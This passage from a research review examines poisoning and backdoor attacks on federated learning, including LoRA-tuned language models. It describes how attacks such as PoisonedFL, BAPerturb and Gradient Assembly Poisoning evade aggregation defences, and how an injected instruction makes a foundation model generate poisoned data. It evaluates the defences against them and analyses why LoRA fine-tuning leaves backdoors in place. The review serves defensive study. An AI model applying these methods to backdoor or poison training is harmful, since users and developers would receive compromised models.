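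Small shifts in clients' updates can do a lot of damage when they recur in every round. In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 clients training on CIFAR-10, with up to two attacking in any round. A Little Is Enough, an attack that uses such shifts, cut accuracy under plain averaging from 82% to 37%. The median and trimmed mean did slightly worse than no defence, at 32% and 36%, while Krum kept accuracy at 73%.

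Krum discards every client's update but one, which can reduce accuracy. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues with 1,000 clients and uneven data, plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Krum reached 46.9%. Multi-Krum, which selects several updates by the same rule and averages them, reached 86.2%. Krum also gives the chosen update its full weight, so an attacker whose update is chosen can replace the model without having to scale it up.

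All three rules are incompatible with secure aggregation, and Krum also requires a lot of computation in large rounds. With 6,500 clients, as in Google's Japanese run, it would have to compare about 21 million pairs of updates. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, plain averaging was the only rule in practical use in 2022.

### Backdoors on inputs that honest clients rarely have

Honest clients correct a backdoor when their own data contradicts it. In the digit experiment, they had correctly labelled sevens from the writers the attacker was targeting. An attacker can avoid this correction by choosing inputs that hardly any other clients have.

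In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues built five backdoors of this kind. One made an image model label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, which worked because CIFAR-10 contains no Southwest planes. Another made a sentiment model classify praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as criticism. The other three involved handwritten digits from old Swedish church records, people in traditional dress, and sentences about Athens.

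| Task | Clients | Clients per round | Attacker takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 200 | 10 | Every 10 rounds |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 | 30 | Every 10 rounds |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 10 | Every 4 rounds |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,948 | 10 | Every 10 rounds |
| Next word on Reddit | 80,000 | 100 | Every 10 rounds |

Wang and colleagues tested the image and sentiment backdoors against norm bounding, Krum, Multi-Krum and a geometric-median rule. Model poisoning with carefully limited updates got past all four. Data poisoning got past norm bounding and the geometric-median rule, but Krum blocked it on both tasks and Multi-Krum on images. When honest clients held half of the rare examples with correct labels, the attack weakened but still worked fairly well. A backdoor triggered by rare inputs affects few people unless the attacker can spread those inputs widely.

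Defences against these backdoors can also hurt honest clients with unusual data. In one test, ten honest clients held correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, and Krum never accepted an update from any of them. In another, an honest client had 588 pictures of planes from a different airline, WOW. Krum rejected that client along with the attacker, and the finished model couldn't recognize WOW's planes.

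### Steady pushes from fake clients

An attacker who runs fake clients has no honest data to imitate. MPAF, an earlier attack of this type, pushes the shared model towards a random one. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that the changes such attacks make in different rounds partly cancel out. In a test on handwritten digits, more than 35% of MPAF's changes reversed direction from one round to the next.

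The PoisonedFL attack, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025, randomly picks a direction, up or down, for each parameter at the start and keeps pushing it that way. If a defence shrinks each push to 0.01, 100 pushes in the same direction still move the parameter by 1, whereas 100 pushes in directions chosen at random each time typically move it by only 0.1.

The fake clients also disguise the size of their changes. They use the shared model's movement in the previous round to estimate how much honest clients are changing each parameter, and they copy those proportions. If the model isn't moving in the chosen direction, the server is probably filtering out their updates, so they make their changes smaller.

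Xie and colleagues simulated 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, with a tenth taking part in each round. They tested the PoisonedFL attack on five datasets, four of images and one of shopping records, each with plain averaging and with eight defences. The attack raised the error rate by 16 to 91 percentage points across the 45 combinations, and in 29 of them the model did about as badly as random guessing, or worse. A detector that looked for clients always pushing the model in the same direction didn't solve the problem, because the attack could flip a small random part of its directions each round and remain almost as effective.

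A model reduced to guessing would fail the usual checks before release, so the attack would waste months of training rather than mislead millions of users. Updates that push parameters steadily in one direction would be more dangerous if used to plant a backdoor, which Xie and colleagues did not test. Repeated compression might not remove the effect of these updates, since a parameter that keeps drifting in one direction eventually crosses a rounding boundary.

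### Poison in a few neurons, or at the edge of the honest range

Many attacks alter every parameter, which gives a defence many changes to measure. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning with A Pill*, confine the poison to a thin path through the network, with a single neuron or channel in most layers. They choose neurons with large connecting weights so that this small path has a large influence. They make the rest of the update resemble one from an honest client, then adjust the whole update so that its overall length and direction look normal.

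The method strengthens existing attacks. In one experiment, five of 50 clients were malicious and the model learned to recognize clothing from unevenly divided Fashion-MNIST pictures. With an attack originally designed against the trimmed mean, the results were:

| Rule | Error without an attack | Error with the original attack | Error with the poison in a small subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 11.3% | 12.1% | 45.5% |
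| Median | 14.0% | 15.3% | 28.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 11.4% | 12.2% | 14.6% |

With ten malicious clients, the error under Multi-Krum rose to 68.7%. The trimmed mean held up fairly well against this attack, with an error of 22.3%. The original attack did slightly more damage to the trimmed mean, so concentrating the poison does not always make an attack more effective.

Guo and colleagues also report a cross-device test, in which the error rate rose by 28 percentage points on average. They simulated the cross-device setting by having the server pick 40% of the 30 to 50 clients in each round. Each client still took part every two or three rounds, whereas phones in the Japanese run contributed about twice in 3,000 rounds.

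In *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, also published in 2026, Zhao, Shi and colleagues observe that every defence draws some boundary around the updates it accepts. Their attack, BAPerturb, searches for an update near that boundary and alters its direction slightly, so that the server accepts it and the model drifts a little further each round. They simulated 1,000 clients for CIFAR-10 and for handwritten digits, and 3,400 for Fashion-MNIST, with a tenth taking part in each of 2,000 rounds.

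On CIFAR-10, BAPerturb made the model no more accurate than random guessing under seven of the 13 rules, including the trimmed mean. The error rate was 84% with the median and 46% with Multi-Krum. It was much lower with two newer rules: 18% with FLAME, which groups similar updates before combining them, and 20% with RoseAgg, which is designed to resist colluding clients.

However, each of the newer rules failed against an older attack in the same comparison. FLAME's error rate reached 77% under FedPerturb, and RoseAgg's reached 44% under ByzMean. A server can't know which attack to expect, so a rule's worst result matters more than its result against the latest attack. It's also hard to judge how practical BAPerturb is, because the paper gives the attacker's share of clients only as less than half.

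### Why more parameters give an attacker more room

Honest updates differ from one another in many small ways. Suppose each parameter typically varies by an amount s from client to client. The matrix W from the LoRA example has 16,777,216 parameters, so an honest update lies about √16,777,216 × s = 4,096 × s from the average, but only about s from it along any one direction picked in advance.

An attacker can move an update by the full 4,096 × s in a single direction. The malicious update is then no further from the average than an honest one, and no further from each honest update than the honest updates are from each other, so Krum's distances don't distinguish it from them. If the chosen direction spreads the change evenly over all the parameters, each one moves by only s, so the median and trimmed mean don't distinguish it either.

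In a plain average over 1,000 clients, this one attacker still moves the model by about 4.1 × s in the chosen direction, while the random differences between honest clients mostly cancel, leaving about 0.03 × s. For the LoRA adapter on the same matrix, which has 65,536 parameters, the attacker's contribution falls to about 0.26 × s, a sixteenth as much but still eight times the noise from honest clients. Real updates vary much more in some directions than in others, so these figures only indicate the scale of the problem. The shift matters only if it changes the model's behaviour and honest clients' updates don't counteract it, which is why rare inputs suit an attacker.

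Most theoretical guarantees for robust aggregation depend directly on the number of parameters in an update, as Shejwalkar and colleagues point out. According to Xie and colleagues, even a guarantee that a model's parameters will change only slightly doesn't ensure that its answers will change only slightly too.

Honest clients' updates vary even more when their data differ, and a rule that narrows this range can make the model worse when nobody is attacking. Zhang and colleagues trained a news recommender with 50 clients, all of them honest. On a ranking measure where guessing scores 50, plain averaging scored 65.2, while two defences, the median and Krum, scored 54.1 and 52.9. The defences lost most of the improvement over guessing. People's typing probably varies at least as much as their taste in news.

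For large models, this suggests that rules based on distance or on ordinary-looking values will get weaker as the number of trained parameters grows. Wang and colleagues found evidence consistent with this in an experiment where wider versions of their image and sentiment models were easier to backdoor. Model replacement might also work from the first round, because federated training of a foundation model starts from a base that has already converged. But freezing the base and training only an adapter leaves the attacker far fewer parameters to use. Experiments with adapters on real language models are better evidence than extrapolation from image classifiers.

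### Filtering with a few trusted clients

EnCAgg, the defence that Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, tries to avoid the problem of dimension by comparing updates in only two dimensions. The server finds the two directions in which the round's updates differ most and plots every update on that plane. Attackers who push the model in the same direction should form a visible group there. The server then looks for dense clusters and keeps the one that contains updates from a few clients known to be honest.

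Updates from honest clients with unusual data may fall outside that cluster. To include them, a small neural network generates artificial points around the cluster's edge, and the server clusters everything again. The artificial points can connect honest outliers to the cluster, while more distant updates stay out. The server then discards the artificial points and averages only the real updates left in the cluster.

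When 10% of clients were malicious and used the A Little Is Enough attack on CIFAR-10, EnCAgg kept 81.0% accuracy, compared with 81.6% without an attack. When 60% were malicious, it kept 80.7%, while plain averaging fell to 16.8%. EnCAgg can withstand a malicious majority because it uses trusted clients, so the server doesn't have to assume that most clients are honest. On the news task with only honest clients, where the median and Krum did badly, EnCAgg matched plain averaging.

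An attacker who knows about the plane can hide changes in the directions it leaves out. Zhang and colleagues tested this attack, and EnCAgg still reached 97.5% accuracy with 10% malicious clients and 94.7% with 60%. The 10% result is little evidence that EnCAgg works, because the attack was weak enough that plain averaging reached 95.5%. The 60% result is more convincing, since plain averaging fell to 73.1%.

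EnCAgg would be hard to use on phones. The simulations had only 20 to 50 clients, and the server saw separate updates from single batches of data, which is the riskiest arrangement for users' privacy. A company could use its own test phones as the trusted clients, but their data might not resemble its customers' data. The plane would probably also be less revealing with a single attacker in a round of 1,000, which is the usual case at the 0.01% ceiling, because a lone attacker cannot form a group.

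### How many phones these attackers would need

One successful attack in a simulation proves that a rule can be beaten under the simulated conditions, but it doesn't show that anyone could get control of as many clients as the simulation assumes. The next table converts the attackers' shares of clients into numbers of phones, based on the 35.5 million available for Google's Japanese run.

| Simulation | Clients | Attacker's share | Equivalent number of phones |
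|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, word prediction | 83,293 | 0.01% | 3,550 |
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 200 | About 1% of updates | 355,000 |
| Sun and colleagues, one attacker in every round | 3,383 | 3.3% | 1.2 million |
| Guo and colleagues | 30 to 50 | 10% or 20% | 3.6 or 7.1 million |
| Xie and colleagues | 1,200 genuine | Fake clients equal to 20% of genuine ones | 7.1 million fake phones |
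| Zhao and colleagues | 1,000 to 3,400 | Less than 50% | Fewer than 17.8 million |
| Zhang and colleagues | 20 to 50 | 10% or 60% | 3.6 or 21.3 million |

Only the word-prediction attack stays within the 0.01% ceiling for model poisoning, and the server it attacked had no defence. The attackers who clearly beat a defence supplied about 1% of the updates or more, at least a hundred times the ceiling. Fake clients could supply that share only where device checks are weak.

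When Wang and colleagues let an attacker into only one round in 100, or about 0.1% of all updates, the backdoor took hold more slowly but still took hold after enough training. The server used plain averaging, so the experiment doesn't show whether norm bounding would have stopped an attack this slow.

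## Experiments on language models trained through adapters

Federated training of a large language model usually means training a LoRA adapter, because few clients could train or upload the whole model. Each client returns two thin matrices, A and B, for every weight matrix it adapts. This gives an attacker fewer parameters to work with, but it also changes the arithmetic of averaging. Several research teams have tested attacks and defences in this setting on foundation models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their experiments resemble training on phones in the kind of model used, but they have only 10 to 25 clients, fewer than training on phones would involve.

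### Why separate averages go wrong

A common method, FedIT, averages the clients' A matrices and their B matrices separately. But the model uses the product BA, and the product of the averages generally differs from the average of the products.

Suppose one client sends A = 2 and B = 0, and another sends A = 0 and B = 2. Each client's product is 0, so neither update alone would change the model. But the averages are A = 1 and B = 1, whose product is 1.

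The unwanted change comes from multiplying one client's A by the other client's B. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) separates these mixed products from the clients' own:

B̄ × Ā = Σ pᵢ² × BᵢAᵢ + Σ pᵢpⱼ × BᵢAⱼ

Here B̄ and Ā are the averages, pᵢ is client i's share of the average, and the second sum covers every pair of different clients. With ten equally weighted clients, each client's own product gets a weight of 1/100 instead of the 1/10 it would get in a true average. The other 90% of the weight goes to mixed products, which no client trained.

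In ordinary training the error is much smaller than in this example, because all clients start the round from the same two matrices. If A and B both start at 1, and one client raises A to 1.1 while the other raises B to 1.1, both products are 1.1. Multiplying the averages gives 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.1025, which is almost the same. The error grows when the clients' matrices move far apart, either because their data differ greatly or because one client is an attacker.

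### Gradient Assembly Poisoning

*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on servers that check A and B separately but not their product. Suppose an attacker joins the two clients above and sends A = 2 and B = 2. Both numbers lie within the honest range, so they pass the separate checks, but the attacker's product is 4 while both honest products are 0. The averages of A and B both become 1.33, and the change to the model rises from 1 to 1.78.

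In Gradient Assembly Poisoning, the attacker first trains an adapter outside the federation to produce the unwanted behaviour, then uses it as a target. In each round, the malicious client sends matrices that pull the shared averages towards the target. These matrices stay about as close to the averages, and to the client's own previous matrices, as is usual for honest clients. The model drifts towards the target over many rounds, and malicious clients don't need to coordinate.

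Dong and colleagues trained five models to follow general instructions, using ten simulated clients, two of them malicious. All ten took part in every round. BLEU measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Less fluent text has higher perplexity.

| Model | BLEU, clean → attacked | Perplexity, clean → attacked | Explicitly malicious answers, clean → attacked |
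|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.69 → 0.66 | 5.9 → 5.2 | 0% → 0.7% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 0.76 → 0.57 | 21.3 → 70.1 | 0.3% → 5.6% |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.80 → 0.71 | 14.9 → 30.4 | 1.4% → 6.6% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.77 → 0.83 | 21.6 → 33.7 | 0.4% → 3.7% |
| LLaMA-33B | 0.81 → 0.81 | 18.0 → 38.0 | 3.1% → 5.1% |

The BLEU results are inconsistent. Dong and colleagues report in their text that BLEU fell from 0.83 to 0.71 on LLaMA-13B, which matches the 14.5% drop in their abstract. But in their detailed results, shown here, BLEU rises on that model, and 0.71 is the score for LLaMA-7B.

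Malicious answers are better evidence that the attack worked. They became more common on all five models, though they never exceeded 7% of answers. The paper's most dramatic figure, an 833% increase in factual errors on LLaMA-7B, comes from one category, geography and engineering, where the error rate rose from 0.81% to 7.56%. On ChatGLM the attack also more than tripled perplexity, which an ordinary quality test would probably catch.

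The attack evaded the three detectors in the test. A limit on the size of each matrix caught no malicious updates, and neither did Spectral Signatures, which looks for unusual directions in the data. FoolsGold, which looks for clients whose updates are suspiciously alike, caught 1.2% of them.

### Checking or averaging the products

Dong and colleagues suggest that the server also check the product of the adapter's two matrices, but they didn't test this and warn that it would lose some of LoRA's efficiency. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and a rank-8 adapter, computing the full product takes about 134 million multiplications per client.

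A server that needs only the length of the product can get it much more cheaply:

length² of BA = trace(BᵀB × AAᵀ)

BᵀB and AAᵀ are 8-by-8 matrices, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. The calculation takes about half a million multiplications, 256 times fewer than forming the whole product. A similar formula gives the distance between two clients' products, so norm bounding and Krum could both work on products with modest computation. The median and trimmed mean compare individual parameters and would need the whole product.

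A product check would catch the attacker in the example, whose product of 4 stands out. It might not catch the published attack, Gradient Assembly Poisoning, which pulls the average A and the average B towards their targets separately and so doesn't depend on an unusual product. An attacker who knew about the check could probably also limit the product and accept slower progress.

Results with a different backdoor attack also suggest that a product check wouldn't be enough. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) applied the AlignIns detector to the products from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It missed up to a quarter of the attacker's adapters and rejected more than a third of the honest ones.

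Averaging the products would remove the mixed terms but not the attacker's contribution. In the three-client example, the average of the products is 4/3 with the attacker and 0 without, a shift of 1.33, compared with 0.78 under separate averaging. Exact averaging makes honest training more accurate, but the server still needs a way to recognize malicious updates.

Averaging the products is also hard with many clients. *FedFit* (2026) points out that the average of K products of rank r can have rank K × r, so it may not fit in an adapter of rank r. One remedy is to keep only the r components with the largest singular values. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) reports that this kept 94.6% of the update's strength on average, measured by its singular values. *FraQ* (2026) offers a way to find those components without building the full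 matrix. With thousands of phones, the loss could be larger because their updates point in many more directions.

Another method, FLoRA, stacks all the clients' adapters and sends the stack to every client. The download grows in proportion to the number of clients, according to *Spectral Transformation for Layer-wise Global Rank Discovery in Federated LoRA* (2026). For the example matrix, each adapter takes 131 kilobytes, so a stack from 1,000 phones would take 131 megabytes, about four times the size of the full matrix.

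*FedEx-LoRA* (2024) averages the adapter matrices A and B separately, then corrects the resulting error by adding it to the frozen weights. A phone would have to update its compressed base model and quantize it again in every training round, which could make compression-activated attacks possible again.

Secure aggregation rules out most of these checks and corrections. The server can add up the hidden A matrices and the hidden B matrices, which is all FedIT needs, but it can't work out the product of any one client's A and B. Clients could upload the products instead, but each would take 34 megabytes, compared with 131 kilobytes for the two matrices.

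A simpler solution is to give every client the same frozen A and train only B. Averaging the clients' B matrices and multiplying the result by the shared A then gives exactly the average of their products, even under secure aggregation. However, the adapter can learn less, and the server still can't inspect any one client's B.

### Tainted data on honest clients

An attacker may not need to control any clients. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies honest clients that unknowingly train on poisoned examples, for instance because they collected text from the same public source. The experiments used ten clients, two 7-billion-parameter models (Vicuna and Llama 2) and two sets of factual questions. The trigger was either a natural word, "Firstly", or a meaningless string such as "cf".

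When 10% of every client's examples were poisoned, the attack success rate ranged from 93% to nearly 100%. With 2% poisoned, it was still over 70%, and it levelled off near 95% once about 6% were poisoned. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly.

Averaging offers little protection here because the poison affects every client. If one client in ten pushes the model by 0.1 towards a backdoor, the average moves by 0.01, but if all ten do, it moves by the full 0.1. Meanwhile, differences between the honest parts of their updates partly cancel.

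The signal also fades during training. Poisoned examples cause large errors at first, so they strongly affect the updates. Once the model has learned the backdoor, those errors nearly disappear, and updates from affected clients look much like those from clean ones. A server that starts checking late in training may find nothing unusual even though the backdoor works.

The paper's results are more favourable to existing defences than its abstract, which calls them "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat. Krum and FreqFed, which converts updates to frequencies and looks for groups of similar ones, kept attack success close to zero when fewer than half of the clients had tainted data. A third defence, FoundationFL, did worse. All three failed once most clients had tainted data. Krum's failure is unsurprising because it picks one client's update and must pick a tainted one if there are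 no others.

In the same experiments, the attack's success depended heavily on how many clients had poisoned data. When only one client in ten had it, in 10% of its examples, the attack worked less than 1% of the time, even without a defence. With four such clients, it worked more than 60% of the time.

The 0.1% ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues put on data poisoning limits how many phones an attacker can compromise, so it doesn't apply to this attack, in which the attacker has to get poisoned text into ordinary people's data. That would be difficult with a keyboard that learns from what its owner types, and easier with an assistant that trains on incoming messages. But poisoning 2% of the examples across the whole federation would mean planting a great deal of text on millions of phones.

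The simulated clients also trained on all their data in each of 100 rounds, so the model saw every poisoned example about 100 times. In Google's training run for its Japanese keyboard, each phone contributed a little over twice on average.

### Removing poisoned examples before training

*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that honest clients clean their own data before the first round. Each client computes the gradient of one small adapter matrix for every training example, converts the gradients to frequencies and groups examples with similar results. Poisoned examples tend to form their own group because they all train the model to give the same response to the trigger.

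A client whose data are mostly poisoned could mistake the poisoned group for the normal one. Each client therefore sends the server the centre of its largest group. The server clusters these centres, averages those in the largest cluster and sends the average back as a shared centre. Clients then regroup their examples and keep only those in the group that contains the shared centre.

The main tests used 25 clients, four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, with 10% of each client's data poisoned. The attacker wanted the model to add an invitation to click a malicious link. ProtegoFed found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced attack success to zero in all 16 combinations. Krum and FreqFed did badly here because every client had poisoned data. In 13 of the 16 tests, the backdoor still worked at least 74% of the time under either defence.

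These tests also include models small enough for phones. Without a defence, the backdoor worked 80.1% of the time on Llama-3.2-1B and 98.4% on Llama-3.2-3B, and ProtegoFed stopped it on both. However, the published scores imply that nearly half the examples ProtegoFed removed on the 1-billion-parameter model were clean. Its extra steps took about 13 seconds on the researchers' hardware, roughly 1% of total training time.

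ProtegoFed assumes that the clients are organizations that want to remove poisoned examples from their data. On three of the four datasets, each client had 200 examples, and a phone with only a handful would have few to group. A malicious phone could also skip the cleaning. When 40% of clients were malicious, the remaining clients still found over 99% of their own poisoned examples, but the final model's backdoor worked 40% of the time. Adding FreqFed reduced that rate to zero.

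### Finding clients that agree too much

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for clients whose updates are suspiciously similar, since malicious clients share a goal and honest clients train on different data. The server builds a graph in which each client is a node and connects two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates exceeds 0.8. It then computes three measures of each client's position in the graph and excludes clients whose positions differ from the majority's.

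The simulations used ten clients, up to four of them malicious, and three models with about 7 billion parameters. In the main detection test, in which a trigger made the model insult users, FedGraph caught 95.5% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged 2.3% of honest ones. FreqFed and FLAME caught fewer than half of the malicious updates in every version of the attack.

Chen and colleagues summarize attack success under FedGraph as below 10%, but several of their results are higher. One backdoor made LLaMA comply with harmful requests 21% of the time, and another made it refuse harmless ones 18% of the time. When models classified film reviews, attacks succeeded 29% to 50% of the time. That result may reflect poor classification more than a working backdoor, because the models gave the attacker's answer about as often when the trigger was absent.

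FedGraph is weakest against a lone attacker. When one of ten clients was malicious, it caught only 30% to 40% of that client's updates. The attacks were also weaker, with an average success rate of about 10% under plain averaging, although one reached 37%. At the 0.01% ceiling, most rounds of 1,000 phones would include no attacker, and an attacker who did get in would nearly always be alone.

Multiplying updates, as in model replacement, didn't solve the lone attacker's problem. When Chen and colleagues doubled malicious updates, the language model collapsed into repeated words. This is some evidence that model replacement may not work as well on adapters as it did on small word predictors.

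These models performed poorly even without such an extreme attack. Under FedGraph, perplexity was 353 and BLEU was 0.013, while perplexity under plain averaging was over 250,000. FedGraph was clearly the best of the four methods compared, but its scores don't show that the model was still usable as an assistant.

In one comparison, differential privacy blocked every backdoor, but the noise it added turned the model's output into nonsense. The noise may not have this effect on phones, where training rounds are far larger.

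### Testing adapters by their behaviour

Biswas and colleagues studied federations without a central server, in which each participant exchanges adapters with its neighbours and averages them. In a federation of sixteen participants with three neighbours each, one participant planted a backdoor that made the model refuse any request containing the trigger. With no defence, the backdoor succeeded on average 48% to 63% of the time in the models of the attacker's neighbours. Honest participants also passed the backdoor on to others.

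The CHORUS defence tests each adapter's behaviour. The recipient shows the model a few example questions and answers, including one refusal linked to a word the recipient chose. A model with a backdoored adapter repeats that refusal much more readily than one with a clean adapter, even though the word isn't the attacker's trigger. All the recipients then vote on whether to reject the adapter.

A second test is meant to recover the attacker's refusal sentence from the model's answers. Showing a sentence to a clean model makes the model much more likely to repeat it, but a backdoored model has already memorized the refusal sentence, so showing it makes little difference.

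Each test alone missed some backdoored adapters, but together they caught all of them in the main experiments and wrongly rejected at most 4.7% of honest ones. The backdoor's average success rate among the attacker's neighbours fell to 2.2% or less. An attacker who trained an adapter specifically to evade the first test succeeded in a later round, but the second test still caught the adapter.

Both tests check for refusals, so they don't show that CHORUS would detect a backdoor that inserts a link or writes insecure code. They also make training take three to four times as long, on graphics processors with up to 80 gigabytes of memory. Phones couldn't reasonably run the tests on each other's adapters. A server could, but only if it had access to individual updates. Under secure aggregation, it could still test the averaged adapter before release, although Biswas and colleagues didn't design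 the tests for that.

### How closely these tests resemble phones

| Study | Clients | Source of the poison | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 10 | Two malicious clients | 124 million to 33 billion |
| Zhao, Hu and Liu | 10 | Tainted data on one to ten honest clients | 7 billion |
| Zhao and colleagues (ProtegoFed) | 25 | Tainted data on honest clients, sometimes with malicious clients as well | 1 to 70 billion |
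| Chen and colleagues (FedGraph) | 10 | One to four malicious clients | About 7 billion |
| Biswas and colleagues (CHORUS) | 16 | One to three malicious participants | 7 and 8 billion |

The small number of clients in these experiments is a much bigger obstacle to applying the research to phones than model size, since the backdoors already work on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Even one attacker among 16 clients is 6.25%, or 625 times the 0.01% ceiling for model poisoning. In the experiments with malicious clients, the attacker also took part in every round. None of the five studies simulated thousands of phones that each take part once or twice.

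None of the five papers reports using a quantized base model with adapters on top, the arrangement a phone would most likely use. Quantization wouldn't obviously prevent these attacks. The attacker's phone has the same compressed base model as everyone else's, so the attacker can train a malicious adapter to work with it.

Compression could, however, make the server's tests less reliable. A phone runs the adapter on the rounded base, so a server that tests the same adapter on the full-precision base is testing a different model. An attacker might be able to design an adapter that misbehaves only on the rounded version. The server can avoid this particular problem by testing the adapter on the same compressed base that phones use.

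Merging the adapter into the base before release would make the outcome harder to predict, because quantizing the merged weights can wipe out small changes or magnify them. Quantization could therefore erase a backdoor that worked in the adapter or strengthen one that barely worked.

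## Experiments on whether planted behaviour survives further training

A backdoor harms users only if it survives until the developer releases the model. Federated training can continue for weeks after an attacker's last update, and honest clients' updates may weaken the backdoor in that time. But each new round also gives attackers a chance to plant a backdoor or restore one that has faded.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, approximate what one small step of honest training does to a backdoor:

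backdoor loss after ≈ backdoor loss before − η × (b · h)

The backdoor loss is low when the model reliably gives the attacker's answer to triggered inputs. A small step of honest training changes this loss by about −η b·h, where η is the step size, b is the gradient of the backdoor loss, and h is the gradient of the honest training loss. The dot product b·h is the sum of the two gradients multiplied parameter by parameter. If h is (0.2, −0.1) and b is (−0.3, 0.1), b·h is −0.07, so the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If b is (0.3, 0.1) instead, b·h is +0.05, so the backdoor loss falls and honest training makes the backdoor stronger.

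An attacker who keeps taking part can also offset the fading. Suppose each poisoned update adds 1 unit of strength to a backdoor, the attacker takes part in one round in ten, and honest training removes 2% of the strength per round. The strength levels off at 5 units, where the average gain of 0.1 per round equals the loss. With a 1% loss per round, it would level off at 10.

If the model contains a backdoor when it is released, phones keep that backdoor until the next release, even if later training rounds quickly remove it from the server's copy.

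### Poisoned data from a foundation model

An attacker can plant a backdoor before federated training starts, without taking part in it. Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, study servers that ask a foundation model for synthetic examples because the real data stays with the clients. The server trains a small starting model on these examples and sends it to every client. By inserting an instruction into the server's requests, the attacker makes the foundation model add a trigger to some examples and mislabel them, which gives the starting model a backdoor. The clients train on clean data, so their updates look normal.

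GPT-4 generated the text and Dall-E generated the images, with 10,000 examples per dataset. A fifth of the examples outside the attacker's chosen class were poisoned. The federated models were ResNet-18 for images and DistilBERT, a small language model, for text. GPT-4 and Dall-E only supplied data, so the experiments don't test federated training of a foundation model.

With 100 simulated clients, ten taking part in each round, the new attack succeeded 94% to 96% of the time on CIFAR-10 after 50 rounds. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, it succeeded 82% to 90% of the time with 20 clients. A conventional attack through one malicious client succeeded less than 10% of the time in the same settings. On news articles, with ten clients, the new attack succeeded 71% to 79% of the time.

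Li, Wu and Wang tried seven defences. Krum left the attack's success rate at 80% or more in the image tests with 100 and 20 clients, which is unsurprising because no client's update was malicious. Pruning the finished model worked better, but the success rate was still 65% to 85%. On news articles, differential privacy reduced the success rate to between 39% and 51%, but it also lowered accuracy by 9 to 17 percentage points.

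The server uses the poisoned examples again in every round, when it trains the shared model to imitate the clients' combined answers, although Li, Wu and Wang call the attack one-time poisoning. This repeated training restores the backdoor as honest training removes it. When they poisoned only the starting model, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 gradually fell to about 10%. When they started with a clean model and used poisoned examples in the later rounds, the success rate took 40 rounds to pass 80%.

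Text models may forget more slowly. *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested an earlier version of the attack that poisoned only the starting model. After 50 rounds, DistilBERT still gave the attacker's answer for 94–99% of triggered news articles, compared with about 1–2% for a clean model. The clients trained for only three iterations per round at a low learning rate, so the model may not have changed enough to lose the backdoor. The attack was less effective on images.

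This attack route is plausible for phones because Google already tunes Gboard's proofreading model on synthetic text. The attacker would still have to tamper with the server's requests or the foundation model that processes them.

### Why LoRA can leave a backdoor in place

A LoRA adapter cannot change the base model's weights, so it can counter a backdoor in them only by adding an update strong enough to outweigh it. Luong and Chen (2026) calculate how strong that update must be in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*.

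LoRA normally multiplies the adapter by a scaling factor s, so a layer computes (W + s × BA)x. Suppose the base weights W score the attacker's answer 6 points above the right one when the trigger is present. If the adapter BA raises the right answer's score by 0.5 points relative to the attacker's before scaling, the right answer scores higher only when s is greater than 12.

Luong and Chen derive a general threshold for a simplified model with one linear layer:

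s must exceed [p / (c − t)] × [σ(W) / σ(BA)]

Here σ is a matrix's largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch an input. The strength of the backdoor's push towards the attacker's answer is p, measured relative to σ(W). The adapter's push towards the right answer on a clean input is c, and t is the most that adding the trigger can change that push, both relative to σ(BA). The formula applies only if c is larger than t. (The paper defines p only as a minimum, but the threshold is correct only if p is the backdoor's full strength.)

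For example, let p be 0.3, c be 0.4 and t be 0.1. If σ(W) is 20 and σ(BA) is 0.5, the threshold is 1 × 40 = 40. Developers commonly set s to about 1 or 2.

Luong and Chen measured adapters in two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and found that their largest singular values were far below those of the base weights. One reason may be that the base model already does the new task well. A backdoored BERT model trained on film reviews classified 86% of customer reviews correctly before any fine-tuning on them. Clean examples then produce few errors, so the adapter has little to learn. If so, the adapter's low rank is not the main problem.

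Luong and Chen planted backdoors in BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and a LLaMA model, then fine-tuned each model on clean data from a related task. The next table gives the range of attack success rates across the three models when the trigger was a rare word. Every rate was above 95% before fine-tuning.

| Clean task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 14% to 78% | 99.7% to 100% | 2% to 7% |
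| Customer reviews | 43% to 99.6% | 93% to 100% | 3% to 7% |
| Grammar | 99.6% to 100% | 100% | 5% to 30% |

LoRA left the backdoor almost intact on every task. Full fine-tuning weakened it more on reviews but didn't help on grammar, so developers can't count on removing a backdoor even by retraining every weight.

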